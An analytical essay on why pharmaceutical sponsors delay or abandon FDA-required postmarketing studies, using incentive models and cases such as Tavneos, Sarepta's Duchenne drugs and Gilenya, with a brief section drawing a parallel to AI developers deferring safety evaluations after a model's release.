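# Why sponsors' incentives to finish safety studies collapse after market entry, and which of the causes apply to released AI models

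## How products reach the market before their studies are finished

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. The company must submit studies, mainly clinical trials, in which patients take the drug and researchers record what happens to them. The FDA often approves a drug while a question about it is still open, on condition that the sponsor (the company that holds the approval and must pay for and run its studies) answers the question while the drug is on sale. Some of these later studies are trials of benefit, which test whether the drug helps patients, and others are studies of harm, which examine what damage it does. Many studies of both kinds run late, and some never finish.

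The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, although FDA reviewers had argued against it, partly because the manufacturer had supplied only "limited safety data" (Hilzenrath 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). The agency ordered a further safety study of 300 patients, but by the fall of 2025 the study had 21. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that it considers possibly or probably due to the drug, and liver damage is one of the side effects the study was supposed to measure.

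### What a sponsor must show first

For an ordinary approval, the sponsor needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works and enough safety data for the FDA to judge the risks acceptable. The evidence that the drug works must come from "adequate and well-controlled" trials, which roughly means trials that compare the drug with something else and guard against chance and bias. For decades the FDA required two such trials by default, to reduce the risk of approving a drug because of a lucky result. If a drug does nothing, one trial will still show a benefit by chance about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both do so about 6 times in 10,000.

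Prasad and Makary (2026) ended that default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, which announced on the agency's behalf that one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would normally be enough. The FDA followed with draft guidance in June. Confirmatory evidence can come from trials in a related disease, from similar drugs or from patient registries, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). This evidence comes before approval and is separate from the confirmatory trials described below, which come after. Practice had changed well before the policy did. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 new approvals have most often relied on one study.

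Prasad and Makary tied the change to a separate FDA initiative to collect more data after products go on sale, so studies done after approval must now supply more of the evidence on both benefit and harm. A second trial before approval tests whether the drug works, and it also puts more patients on the drug under close observation.

Even extensive trials leave some questions unanswered. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, there is a more than one in three chance that none of the first thousand people to take the drug will have it. Trials in adults also don't establish how a drug behaves in children. The FDA can approve a drug before such questions are answered.

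### Accelerated approval, step by step

The FDA also approves some drugs before studies have answered the main question, whether the drug helps. This route, called accelerated approval, grew out of the HIV/AIDS crisis and is for drugs that treat serious conditions.

Accelerated approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is used in place of a clinical endpoint. Clinical endpoints measure how patients feel, how they function or whether they survive, and may take years to observe. Surrogates are quicker to measure, but a treatment can improve a surrogate without improving the clinical outcome, even when the two are correlated. A drug might shrink tumors without lengthening anyone's life. Researchers have checked some surrogates well enough that the FDA accepts them for ordinary approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck,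 Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of lowering LDL cholesterol, which stands in for preventing heart attacks and strokes. Accelerated approval has a lower standard, under which the surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit.

If the FDA is satisfied on that point, it approves the drug and the sponsor can start selling it. The sponsor must also run a confirmatory trial to verify the clinical benefit by a date it agrees on with the agency. Under a reform Congress passed in late 2022, the FDA can require the trial to be under way before approval, and sponsors must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

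Finally, if the FDA accepts that the trial has verified the benefit, it changes the accelerated approval to a regular one (conversion). If the trial fails or is never completed, the product or that particular use of it may leave the market (withdrawal), either because the sponsor gives it up or because the FDA requires it.

The leukemia drug imatinib shows how well accelerated approval can work. The FDA approved it in 2001 based on blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that its effect on deaths later became visible in national cancer statistics. The agency granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite figures showing that half of those approvals converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years.

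Drugs can reach the market on surrogate endpoints through regular approval as well as accelerated approval. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. Regular approval does not require a confirmatory trial, so counts of late confirmatory trials exclude these drugs.

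A delay in confirming a drug's benefit is also a safety problem. Patients accept side effects because they expect the drug to help them, and until the confirmatory trial has results, nobody knows whether it does. If the drug doesn't work, they suffered the side effects for nothing. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, reached the market in 2023, and several children died after treatment. How a doctor or parent should weigh those deaths depends on how much the therapy helps other children, which was also in doubt.

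### Requirements, commitments and status labels

A confirmatory trial is one type of postmarketing requirement, which is a study the FDA legally obliges a sponsor to complete after approval. A postmarketing commitment is a study the sponsor has agreed to in writing but has no legal duty to do. The FDA could only ask for studies of harm until 2007, when it gained the power to order them (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*).

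Sponsors can face a requirement on four legal grounds. The counts below cover requirements still open on September 30, 2024, and come from the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024, which the FDA announced in April 2026.

| Ground for the requirement | What the study asks | Open | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known or possible serious risk | Harm | 885 | 218 (25%) |
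| Pediatric research law | Benefit and harm in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Accelerated approval | Benefit | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| Approval on animal data | Benefit | 18 | 0 |

The last row is unusual because it covers drugs for emergencies in which human trials would be unethical or impossible. The studies of these drugs wait until an emergency happens.

Commitments look healthier than requirements. Of those dating from fiscal 2018, sponsors had fulfilled 69 percent by September 2024, against 35 percent of requirements from the same year. It would be a mistake to conclude that promises work better than orders. The studies differ, and the pediatric ones, which run late most often, are all requirements. Few commitments are trials anyway. For drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, only 15 percent were clinical studies of any kind and most dealt with product quality, according to *Postmarketing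 commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. (The FDA's annual figures leave manufacturing commitments out.)

The FDA gives every study a status. A "pending" study has not started and is not yet due to start. An "ongoing" study is on or ahead of its original schedule, and a "delayed" one is behind it. A study is "submitted" when the FDA has received a final report but has not yet ruled on it, and "fulfilled" once the FDA accepts the report. It is "released" when the FDA no longer requires it, because it is no longer feasible, would no longer be useful, or concerns a product whose approval has been withdrawn. In fiscal 2024 the FDA closed 237 requirements, 81 of them by release. It replaced 19 of those 81 with revised requirements.

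The FDA counted 70 percent of open requirements as on schedule in September 2024. More than half of these (616 of 1,147) were pending studies, which had not yet enrolled any patients or dosed any animals.

The schedule can also be long. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) reports a median deadline of 3.5 years after approval, with a median of 8.7 years for genetic diseases and a longest deadline of 14 years. When the FDA extends the deadline for a pediatric study, the new date replaces the original in its records, so a study can be years behind its first deadline and still count as on schedule. A study that enrolls patients late also loses its "delayed" label if it gets back on schedule in the next phase, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

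The labels can also be harsh on sponsors. Outside pediatric studies, the FDA measures delay against the original schedule even when it has agreed that the sponsor has a good reason for needing more time.

These definitions caused a public dispute in 2017. Researchers writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used FDA data on studies dating from 2009 and 2010 to calculate that sponsors had completed 54 percent of them after five to six years. FDA officials replied that 88 percent of requirements were progressing on schedule. They also objected, fairly, that the researchers had pooled requirements with commitments and had counted terminated and released studies as never started. But the two percentages do not contradict each other, because a study in the fifth year of an eight-year plan can be both on schedule and unfinished.

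### How many studies finish, and how many finish on time

Two more recent studies seem to clash in a similar way. In July 2026, Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues published a seemingly encouraging analysis in *JAMA Network Open* of 370 drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2023. Fifty-nine of the drugs had at least one postmarketing requirement or commitment that counted for the analysis. These covered 88 trials, and sponsors had completed 76 of them (86 percent) by the end of 2023. The 86 percent is a share of trials, although *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) summarized it as completion for nearly nine in ten drugs. It also combines trials of benefit with trials of harm. Sponsors had published results from 94 percent of the completed efficacy trials but only 75 percent of the completed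 safety trials, so even a finished study of harm is less likely to reach doctors.

Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at trials of benefit. They identified 177 confirmatory trials that sponsors owed for accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021. Of the 100 that had finished or come due by September 15, 2021, 54 were late. These included 39 of the 84 cancer trials and 15 of the 16 other trials.

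Siebert's team measured whether trials had finished, while Deshmukh's measured whether they had finished by their deadlines. Deshmukh's data can also be used to estimate roughly how many finished at all. Among the 54 late trials, sponsors had met the requirement or been released from it in 27 cases, a median of one year after the deadline. In 3 cases the sponsor had withdrawn the drug's approved use. The other 24 were still open, a median of 1.8 years overdue. Including the 46 that closed on time, 76 of the 100 trials were closed, which is fairly close to Siebert's 86 percent, although "closed" includes releases and withdrawals as well as completed trials. Still, sponsors in this group more often finished a trial a year or two late than abandoned it.

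Different denominators explain much of the remaining disagreement about confirmatory trials. In 2022 a federal inspector general found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished trials, 35 (about a third) had trials past their original completion dates. The FDA's table gives 17 percent for 2024. Both counts include trials whose deadlines are years away and leave out trials that finished late, which Deshmukh's count includes. Some of the drop since 2021 may also be real improvement after the 2022 reform, but these figures can't separate that from the effect of the denominator.

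Siebert's 86 percent completion rate should not be generalized to all postmarketing studies. It covers 88 trials, while the FDA set 2,091 requirements in fiscal years 2018 through 2024, some of them for laboratory or animal studies. Finishing 86 percent of the trials by 2023 is also fast for a group that includes drugs approved that year, which suggests (this is a guess) that the sample leans toward trials that were short or already running. Of all 316 requirements that date from fiscal 2018, sponsors had fulfilled only 112 by September 2024, the FDA had released 64, and 75 were delayed. Pediatric studies, about half of which test benefit, have an even worse record of meeting deadlines. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* reports that, of the studies that had come due, sponsors completed 24 percent by their original deadlines. Ten years after approval, 60 percent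 of studies were complete, although 92 percent should have been.

Late studies are common everywhere researchers have looked. Abandoned studies are rarer but harder to detect, because a study that will never finish can be listed as "delayed" for years and then removed from the records as "released." None of this research reports a completion rate for studies of harm alone.

### The AI counterpart

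An AI developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download and run, after which it cannot recall the copies. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help someone build a weapon or mislead its user. Developers usually describe their evaluations and results in a system card, a document published around the time of release. Deferred evaluation is safety testing that the developer leaves unfinished at release and promises, or is expected, to complete later. Most safety evaluations test for harm, so the closest drug parallel is the unfinished Tavneos study. The much larger body of evidence on confirmatory trials applies less directly.

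## What a sponsor gains and loses by finishing a study

A sponsor waiting for approval earns nothing from its drug until the trials are done, so every month of delay costs it sales. Once the drug is on the market, the sponsor earns money whether or not it finishes the remaining study. A good result then only lets it keep selling the drug, while a bad result may end those sales.

### The payoffs before and after approval

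A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much this changes the sponsor's calculation. It describes a trial that tests for benefit.

Suppose a drug would earn its sponsor a profit of R a year for T years, until generic copies eliminate the profit. The study costs c and ends in year t. It succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the drug leaves the market with probability q.

A sponsor that has to finish the study before selling anything can sell for only the remaining T − t years, and only if the study succeeds. Its expected profit is

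pR(T − t) − c

so each extra year of study costs it pR.

A sponsor that can sell from the start collects R in each of the t years while the study runs. Afterwards it loses the market only if the study fails and withdrawal follows, and the probability of both is (1 − p)q. Its expected profit is

Rt + [1 − (1 − p)q]R(T − t) − c

Now an extra year of study replaces a year of uncertain sales with a year of certain ones. The sponsor gains (1 − p)qR from each extra year, minus any penalty k it expects to pay per year of delay.

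In a hypothetical case, a product earns $200 million a year in profit for ten years, and its study costs $100 million and has a 60 percent chance of success. If the study fails after approval, there is a 50 percent chance that the product is withdrawn. Each year of delay before approval costs the sponsor an expected $120 million. After approval, each year of delay earns the sponsor an expected $40 million if there is no penalty.

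| Study ends | Expected profit if the sponsor must finish first | Expected profit if the sponsor is already selling |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | $860 million | $1,580 million |
| Year 4 | $620 million | $1,660 million |
| Year 6 | $380 million | $1,740 million |
| Year 8 | $140 million | $1,820 million |
| Never | $0 | $2,000 million |

Never finishing a study saves the sponsor $500 million compared with finishing it on the day sales began. The study's cost accounts for $100 million of that, and the other $400 million is sales the sponsor could expect to lose. Making trials cheaper would therefore remove only a small part of the reason to avoid them.

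Sponsors also gain more from delay when their drugs are less likely to work. A year of delay earns $10 million if the drug has a 90 percent chance of success and $70 million if it has a 30 percent chance. The sponsors with the most to gain from stalling are therefore the ones whose drugs patients most need tested.

A penalty of more than $40 million a year would make delay unprofitable in this example. In practice k has been close to zero: Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, calls enforcement actions over late studies "exceedingly rare." (Regulators who seldom penalize delay probably also seldom withdraw drugs, so k and q tend to move together.)

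The model leaves out discounting, which gives the sponsor another reason to put off the trial, because a dollar spent later costs less than a dollar spent now. It also leaves out some reasons to hurry. Insurers may refuse to pay for a drug with no proven benefit, doctors may prescribe more of it after conversion, and a sponsor with other drugs under review may not want a reputation at the FDA for missing deadlines.

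With the numbers above, a successful study would have to raise the sponsor's yearly profit by a third for an earlier finish to be as attractive as a later one. The increase would have to be even larger to cover the cost of the trial.

### What a successful trial earns

In *Accelerated Approval Of Cancer Drugs* (2022), Frank, Mahnum and Emanuel looked for one such reward, a higher price after a positive confirmatory trial. They reasoned that buyers should be willing to pay more once the trial has reduced uncertainty about the drug. They tested this with the average sales prices of cancer drugs that doctors administer, such as infusions.

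The sample had 16 drugs with 39 approved uses, all of which gained coverage from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, between 2012 and 2018. According to Craven's *'Little incentive' for drugmakers to complete confirmatory trials* (2022), prices rose by an average of 0.65 percent after a positive trial, too little to distinguish from no change, and fell after a negative one.

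If profit rose by the same 0.65 percent in the model, success would earn the sponsor an extra $0.8 million for each year it finished sooner, compared with the $40 million it could earn by waiting. The fall in price after a negative trial makes waiting even more attractive, because failure then costs the sponsor money even if the drug stays on the market.

The study covered only sixteen drugs, so it could easily have missed a modest price rise. A drug also has one price for all its uses, so a positive result for one of several uses might barely change it. And the study measured prices but not the number of patients treated, so a sponsor could still gain from a positive trial by selling more of the drug.

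Prices may also have had little room to rise. No drug in the sample cost less than $5,500 for a 28-day prescription, and a third cost more than $65,000. If sponsors charge from the first day as though the benefit were certain, proving it gives them no grounds to raise the price. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Frank and colleagues' proposal that Medicare and other large insurers set prices that directly reward a completed trial.

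Sponsors collect large sums while their studies are unfinished. In 2022, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, counted 35 approvals with late confirmatory trials. Four of them had trials that were between five and nearly twelve years overdue.

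The 35 late approvals involved 18 drugs. Medicare and Medicaid (the public program for people with low incomes) spent more than $18 billion on them from 2018 to 2021. That averages about $250 million per drug per year from these two programs alone, so the model's $200 million of yearly profit is not outlandish. However, spending is not profit, and a few big sellers probably account for much of the total.

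The $18 billion gives an idea of how much revenue a sponsor can have at stake when it decides how hard to push a trial. It isn't the cost of late trials, because it covers all four years, including time before some of the trials were late, and some of the drugs may work.

The inspector general's report concluded that sponsors "may have little incentive to complete trials promptly" once they can sell the drug. The same report also contains the best evidence against taking the model too literally. In the model, a sponsor that faces no penalty never finishes, but *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* (Craven, 2022) notes that sponsors had completed the confirmatory trials for half of all accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021, and that another 35 approvals had ended in withdrawal.

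Researchers at Amgen, a drug company, found similar figures in 2022 and argued that the pathway was working as intended and that recent concerns rested on a few examples. Amgen has an obvious interest in the matter, but the completion figures do show that many sponsors care about something the model leaves out.

The threat of a penalty may grow with time. The FDA may tolerate a trial that is six months late but not one that is three years late. A sponsor would then stall while the threat was small and finish once it had grown. This would explain why Deshmukh and colleagues found so many trials that closed a year or two after their deadlines, but a trial that struggled to find patients would also finish late, whatever the sponsor wanted.

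### Early sales as payment for the trial

There is a serious case for letting sponsors sell a product before they finish studying it, because some trials are so long and expensive that no company would run them if it had to wait for the result before earning anything.

In the same model, suppose the trial costs $300 million instead of $100 million and takes eight years. A sponsor that must finish the trial before selling the drug can expect two years of sales, worth $240 million after allowing for the chance of failure. It would lose $60 million on average, so it would not run the trial, and patients would never get the drug even if it worked. If the sponsor could sell the drug during the eight-year trial, the project would be very profitable.

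Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) formalize this argument in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*. They model the regulator as a buyer who wants a company to supply a large trial of benefit. Only the company knows what the trial will cost, and the regulator has no cash to offer. The regulator can instead compensate the company by letting it sell the drug during the trial, perhaps to only part of the market, and by promising to accept a weaker final result than it would otherwise demand. They call this promise "leniency."

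The company accepts the regulator's offer if the trial costs no more than

a + (λ₀ + λ₁a) × (chance of final approval)

The variable a is the share of the market open to the company during the trial, and profit is scaled so that selling to the whole market in that period earns 1. λ₀ is the sales the company can expect after final approval if it has sold nothing before, and λ₁a is the extra demand that early sales create as doctors and patients get to know the drug. A larger a raises the sum. Leniency raises the chance of final approval.

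Early sales may expose patients to a drug that does not work, and leniency may leave such a drug on the market for good. The regulator has to offer just enough of each incentive to get the trial done.

If the regulator is confident that the trial is cheap relative to future sales, it should offer no leniency, and should allow early sales only when the drug is promising enough to justify them for patients' sake. If the trial might be too expensive for the company, the best policy depends on how promising the drug is. In the paper's worked example, the least promising drugs are not worth testing. For slightly better ones, the regulator offers leniency but no early sales. As the prospects improve further, it allows more early sales and sets a stricter final standard. For still more promising drugs, it allows fewer early sales, because the high chance of final approval is enough to motivate the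 company. The most promising drugs get full early access and no leniency.

Xu and colleagues estimate that using these tools well could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to society. Their paper gives a good reason for a regulator to approve a drug early even when it knows the drug may well fail. But it leaves out the problem of late trials, because it assumes that a company that takes the offer runs the trial and delivers the result on a fixed date. It also assumes that a company that declines to test gets no sales.

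Real sponsors receive the payment first and deliver the trial later. The Duke paper mentions Orlov and colleagues (2020), who showed that firms may delay reporting bad news to postpone a withdrawal. It also mentions Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi (2021), who studied how regulators can induce compliance. In their model, firms weigh regulatory costs when choosing between longer and shorter testing periods. Those costs correspond to the penalty k in the model above. Without such a cost, a sponsor may collect revenue from early sales and never deliver the trial.

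A sponsor has less to fear from finishing a study if it expects the FDA to accept a weak result, because its chance of success is higher. Raising that chance from 60 to 80 percent in the model would halve the reward for delay, to $20 million a year. The regulator would get the study sooner, but patients would learn less from a study that is easier to pass. Xu and colleagues cite a count of 46 cancer uses that had gone from conditional to final approval, 9 of which had no statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature.

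Early sales also lead to later ones, so delaying a study becomes more valuable over time. According to the paper, a drug's revenue often peaks in its sixth year. Many confirmatory trials come due before then, while sales are still growing, so the sponsor has more sales to lose each year.

The argument that early sales pay for trials is most persuasive for small companies, which may have no other product to sell. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer center, rejected this argument at a November 2023 meeting about two overdue trials of Acrotech Biopharma's lymphoma drugs. According to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*, he said larger, well-funded companies were more committed to completing confirmatory trials. He called it "unacceptable" for a small company to get accelerated approval first and then use the proceeds to pay for the trial.

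A real drawback of Pazdur's position is that it would keep some drugs off the market, at least for a while, if their makers could not raise the money any other way. But the funding argument has another problem, because having the money for a trial does not give a sponsor a reason to spend it. The sponsor in the model earns enough in six months to pay for its $100 million study, but it would still be better off keeping the money.

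If sponsors are late because they are short of cash, their trials should speed up once sales are strong. But if they are late because finishing doesn't benefit them, strong sales should make no difference or slow the trials down.

### Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne

Sarepta Therapeutics is a useful test case because it began with one product and now sells four. All four treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which a faulty gene leaves muscles without dystrophin, a protein they need. Three are exon-skipping drugs, which make cells skip part of the gene so they can produce a shortened form of the protein. Each is for patients with particular mutations. The FDA gave all three accelerated approval because they raised dystrophin levels.

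The dates below come from the FDA's *Ongoing* list of accelerated approvals not yet converted to full approval. The status of the drugs comes from a June announcement by Sarepta (2026).

| Drug | Accelerated approval | Trial originally due | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen (Exondys 51) | September 2016 | May 2021 | Not converted |
| Golodirsen (Vyondys 53) | December 2019 | October 2024 | Trial missed its main goal; conversion under review |
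| Casimersen (Amondys 45) | February 2021 | October 2024 | Trial missed its main goal; conversion under review |

Eteplirsen was the first of the company's products, so in 2016 Sarepta was in the position that the funding argument describes. The FDA required a two-year trial comparing the approved dose with a much higher one. Nearly ten years after approval, and five years after the report was due, eteplirsen still had only accelerated approval. (The FDA's list includes every approval that has not converted, whatever the state of its trial, so it does not show how far this one has got.)

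The FDA approved both sister drugs while eteplirsen's benefit was still unverified. The eteplirsen trial was not yet due then, but it was two years overdue when the gene therapy Elevidys became Sarepta's fourth Duchenne product in 2023. Sponsors want new approvals, so each of these decisions gave the FDA a chance to use leverage, its power to get a study done by withholding something, though it is unclear whether the law would let it delay one drug because of another drug's missing trial. Sarepta's business kept growing without a confirmed benefit for its first drug.

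Sarepta reported revenue of $965.6 million from its three exon-skipping drugs in 2025 and has long been able to afford a trial of eteplirsen, so money can't be the main obstacle any longer. That doesn't prove the company stalled on purpose, because few patients have the right mutation, and those who do can already get the drug without joining a trial.

The ESSENCE trial, the confirmatory trial of the sister drugs golodirsen and casimersen, is better evidence for the other side. It compared the two drugs with a placebo over 96 weeks. Sarepta completed the trial and announced the result in November 2025, about a year after the original due date. By then the FDA had replaced both requirements with new ones due in April 2026.

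Unlike the eteplirsen trial, ESSENCE began before approval. *Two of Sarepta's DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint* (Beaney, 2025) reports that ESSENCE took nine years, so it was already running when the FDA approved the two drugs. The FDA required the sponsor to "complete" the existing study for those drugs, but to "conduct" one for eteplirsen. Both trials had the same sponsor and studied the same disease, but only the one that began before approval finished. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, but the model predicts this difference. A sponsor that starts before approval has a strong reason to design the trial and begin enrolling patients, and has already spent much of the money by the time approval removes that reason.

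Sarepta's drugs did not perform significantly better than the placebo on the trial's main measure, how fast patients could climb four steps. The difference was 0.05 steps per second. Sarepta had chosen that measure less than a year before to replace a six-minute walking test, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The company argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the trial and that the trends favored treatment. It also pointed to studies outside trials in which patients taking the drugs did better than comparable patients not taking them.

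Sarepta's shares fell nearly 40 percent, according to pharmaphorum's *Sarepta shares slide as DMD treatment woes pile up*. The company announced its quarterly results at the same time, so the trial may not explain the whole drop. Still, investors evidently thought finishing this study had made the company worth much less.

Sales of the three exon-skipping drugs have held up far better. They were $228.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Sarepta, 2026), and Sarepta reported $230.6 million for the second. That is about 5 percent below the average quarter of 2025. These figures include eteplirsen, which ESSENCE did not test, so sales of the other two drugs may have fallen by more.

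Both drugs are still on the market. Sarepta's chief executive at the time said in November 2025 that the company had "met our primary post-marketing obligation" by completing the trial. Sarepta then applied to convert both approvals to regular ones despite the trial's failure, and the FDA accepted the applications for review, with a target date of February 28, 2027. If the agency refuses, it could remove the drugs from the market, as BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure* points out. By the target date, Sarepta will have been selling them for almost 16 months since the trial failed.

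In the model, withdrawal immediately follows failure. A lag like this one makes failure less expensive, so a sponsor saves less by never finishing the study. But the sponsor still gains by stalling, because each year of delay postpones any withdrawal by a year.

### When the study looks for harm

All the evidence so far in this section concerns trials of benefit. A sponsor gains even less from finishing a study of harm. A successful confirmatory trial at least leads to conversion, after which the sponsor no longer risks losing the approval for lack of proof. If a safety study finds nothing wrong, the sponsor usually goes on selling the drug as before.

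A bad result may also cost more. Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys now carries the FDA's most serious type of warning, for liver injury and liver failure, and its approval no longer covers patients who cannot walk, according to Sarepta's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026). The company's total revenue fell from $611.1 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $401.3 million in the second quarter of 2026. After accounting for the changes Sarepta lists in licensing, manufacturing and partnership income, product sales fell by about $184 million, mainly because the company sold less Elevidys under the narrower approval.

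So within one company, evidence of harm reduced sales much more than a failed trial of benefit has so far. This is a single example, and the new restrictions followed patient deaths, not the result of a required study. If the pattern is common, sponsors are more reluctant to finish studies of harm than the record of confirmatory trials suggests.

A sponsor that delays a study can also lose the chance to learn how to use its own drug. The FDA gave accelerated approval to the leukemia drug gemtuzumab ozogamicin in May 2000 and left the design of the confirmatory trial to the sponsor. The trial did not begin until 2004, and Herder says it is not clear why. The investigators stopped it early because the drug showed no benefit and several patients who received it had died from its toxic effects. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010.

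In two later trials with a different dosing regimen, patients who received the drug lived longer. The FDA approved a lower-dose version in 2017. An earlier trial might have ended the original sales sooner, as the model predicts, but it might also have led the company to the right dose years earlier.

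## Why trials are hard to fill once the drug is on sale

Approval makes it harder to recruit patients for a trial, even for a sponsor that badly wants a result, because people who qualify for the drug can now get it on prescription.

Suppose a woman has a serious disease, and her doctor mentions a confirmatory trial that would give her an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. Before approval, the trial may be her only way to get the drug. After approval, her doctor can prescribe it, so joining the trial would halve her chance of getting it and add visits and tests. If she thinks the drug probably works, she has good reason to refuse, though the trial might still appeal to her if her insurer won't pay for the drug.

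Doctors are supposed to enroll patients in a randomized trial only if there is real uncertainty about which group will do better, a condition called equipoise. That uncertainty may still exist after an accelerated approval, since nobody has verified the drug's benefit. But a doctor who already prescribes the drug to other patients may find it hard to tell a trial candidate that a placebo might work just as well.

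At a 2023 workshop, regulators pointed out that a late trial doesn't always mean a company is failing to comply, because patients may not want to risk getting an inert or inferior treatment (Phillips, Synnott and colleagues, *Towards a coordinated approach for managing accelerated patient access*, 2024). An FDA cancer official made the same point about control groups in an interview with The Cancer Letter (2022).

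The people who do join may also differ from ordinary patients. Their insurers may refuse to pay for the drug, they may live in countries where it is not yet on sale, or they may be well enough to risk getting a placebo. If the drug helps the sickest patients most, a trial filled with healthier ones will understate its benefit. In a study of harm, healthier participants may have fewer side effects than ordinary patients, which makes the drug look safer than it is.

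### When control patients take the drug anyway

Some patients join the trial, end up in the control group and then get the drug from their own doctor. This is called contamination, and it makes the two groups more alike. (Researchers who need a comparison group working without AI have the same problem.)

Call the drug's true benefit d, measured as the difference between treated and untreated patients. If a share x of the control group takes the drug and benefits as much as everyone else, the average control patient improves by xd. The trial then measures a difference of only

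d − xd = (1 − x)d

Smaller differences are harder to tell apart from chance. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to one over the square of the difference, so contamination multiplies it by

1/(1 − x)²

If 30 percent of the control group takes the drug, the trial needs 1/0.49, or about twice as many patients. If the sponsor can't find them, the trial is less likely to detect a real benefit. The last column of this table shows how likely detection is when a trial designed for an 80 percent chance keeps its original size.

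| Control patients taking the drug | Measured share of the true benefit | Patients needed, relative to plan | Chance of detecting the benefit at the original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 times | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.2 times | 71% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 30% | 70% | 2.0 times | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 times | 29% |

If a share y of the treated group also stops taking the drug and loses the whole benefit, the factor rises to 1/(1 − x − y)². If 20 percent of each group switches, the trial needs nearly three times as many patients.

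Researchers can't solve this by excluding control patients who switch to the drug from the analysis. Those patients may be the ones whose disease is getting worse, so excluding them could make the control group look healthier than it was and the drug look less effective.

Contamination also affects studies of harm, but there it favors the sponsor by making the drug look safer. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of liver injury from 1 percent to 2 percent. If 30 percent of the control group takes it, that group's risk rises to 1.3 percent, and the drug appears to raise the risk by only about half. Sponsors therefore have a commercial reason to prevent contamination in trials of benefit, where it makes success less likely, but not in studies of harm.

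Long studies also lose people who move away, feel better or get tired of appointments. If 10 percent of the remaining participants leave each year, only 35 percent are left after ten years. These losses matter most when a study is meant to detect slow or rare harms, as long studies often are.

The losses can also bias the result. For example, 40 of 1,000 patients might eventually suffer a certain injury. If half of the uninjured patients stay in touch but only a quarter of the injured ones do, researchers will find 10 injuries among 490 people, a rate of 2 percent instead of the true 4 percent. The bias would run the other way if injured patients were more likely to stay, and researchers usually can't tell which has happened.

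### The low-dose Gilenya trial

Gilenya (fingolimod), a pill for multiple sclerosis made by Novartis, won FDA approval in 2010 at a dose of 0.5 mg a day. In its trials, doses from 0.5 to 5 mg had all cut relapses by roughly half, which suggested that a lower dose might also work and have fewer side effects. The FDA wanted a study of 0.25 mg to test both possibilities. More than six years after approval, with $2.8 billion in sales, the study was still unfinished because of trouble recruiting patients, according to Drug Topics' *Post-Approval Studies Aren't Being Conducted*.

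The trial eventually finished, and Cree, Goldman and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Efficacy and Safety of 2 Fingolimod Doses vs Glatiramer Acetate*. The investigators ruled out a placebo because they thought a placebo trial of a drug already on sale lacked equipoise. They compared both fingolimod doses with glatiramer acetate, an established injected drug.

Novartis planned to enroll 2,550 patients. In 2014 it agreed with the FDA to lower the target to 1,960, and in January 2017 it stopped recruiting at 1,064. The trial had 127 sites in six countries, including 100 in the United States. Together the sites enrolled about 20 patients a month, or roughly two per site per year. At that pace, reaching the original target would have taken more than ten years.

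The smaller trial was much less informative about the lower dose, 0.25 mg. As originally planned, the trial had an 80 percent chance of showing that this dose beat glatiramer if the true reduction in relapses was 25 percent. With 1,064 patients, the chance was 44 percent. Patients on the lower dose had 15 percent fewer relapses than those on glatiramer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients on the standard dose had 41 percent fewer relapses than those on glatiramer.

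Cree and colleagues conclude that 0.5 mg is the best dose. They may be right, but they did not design the trial to detect a difference between the two doses. Brain scans also showed 42 percent fewer new or growing lesions on the lower dose than on glatiramer, so the lower dose probably had some effect. Eight years after approval, doctors still had no firm answer on whether a smaller dose would be enough for some patients.

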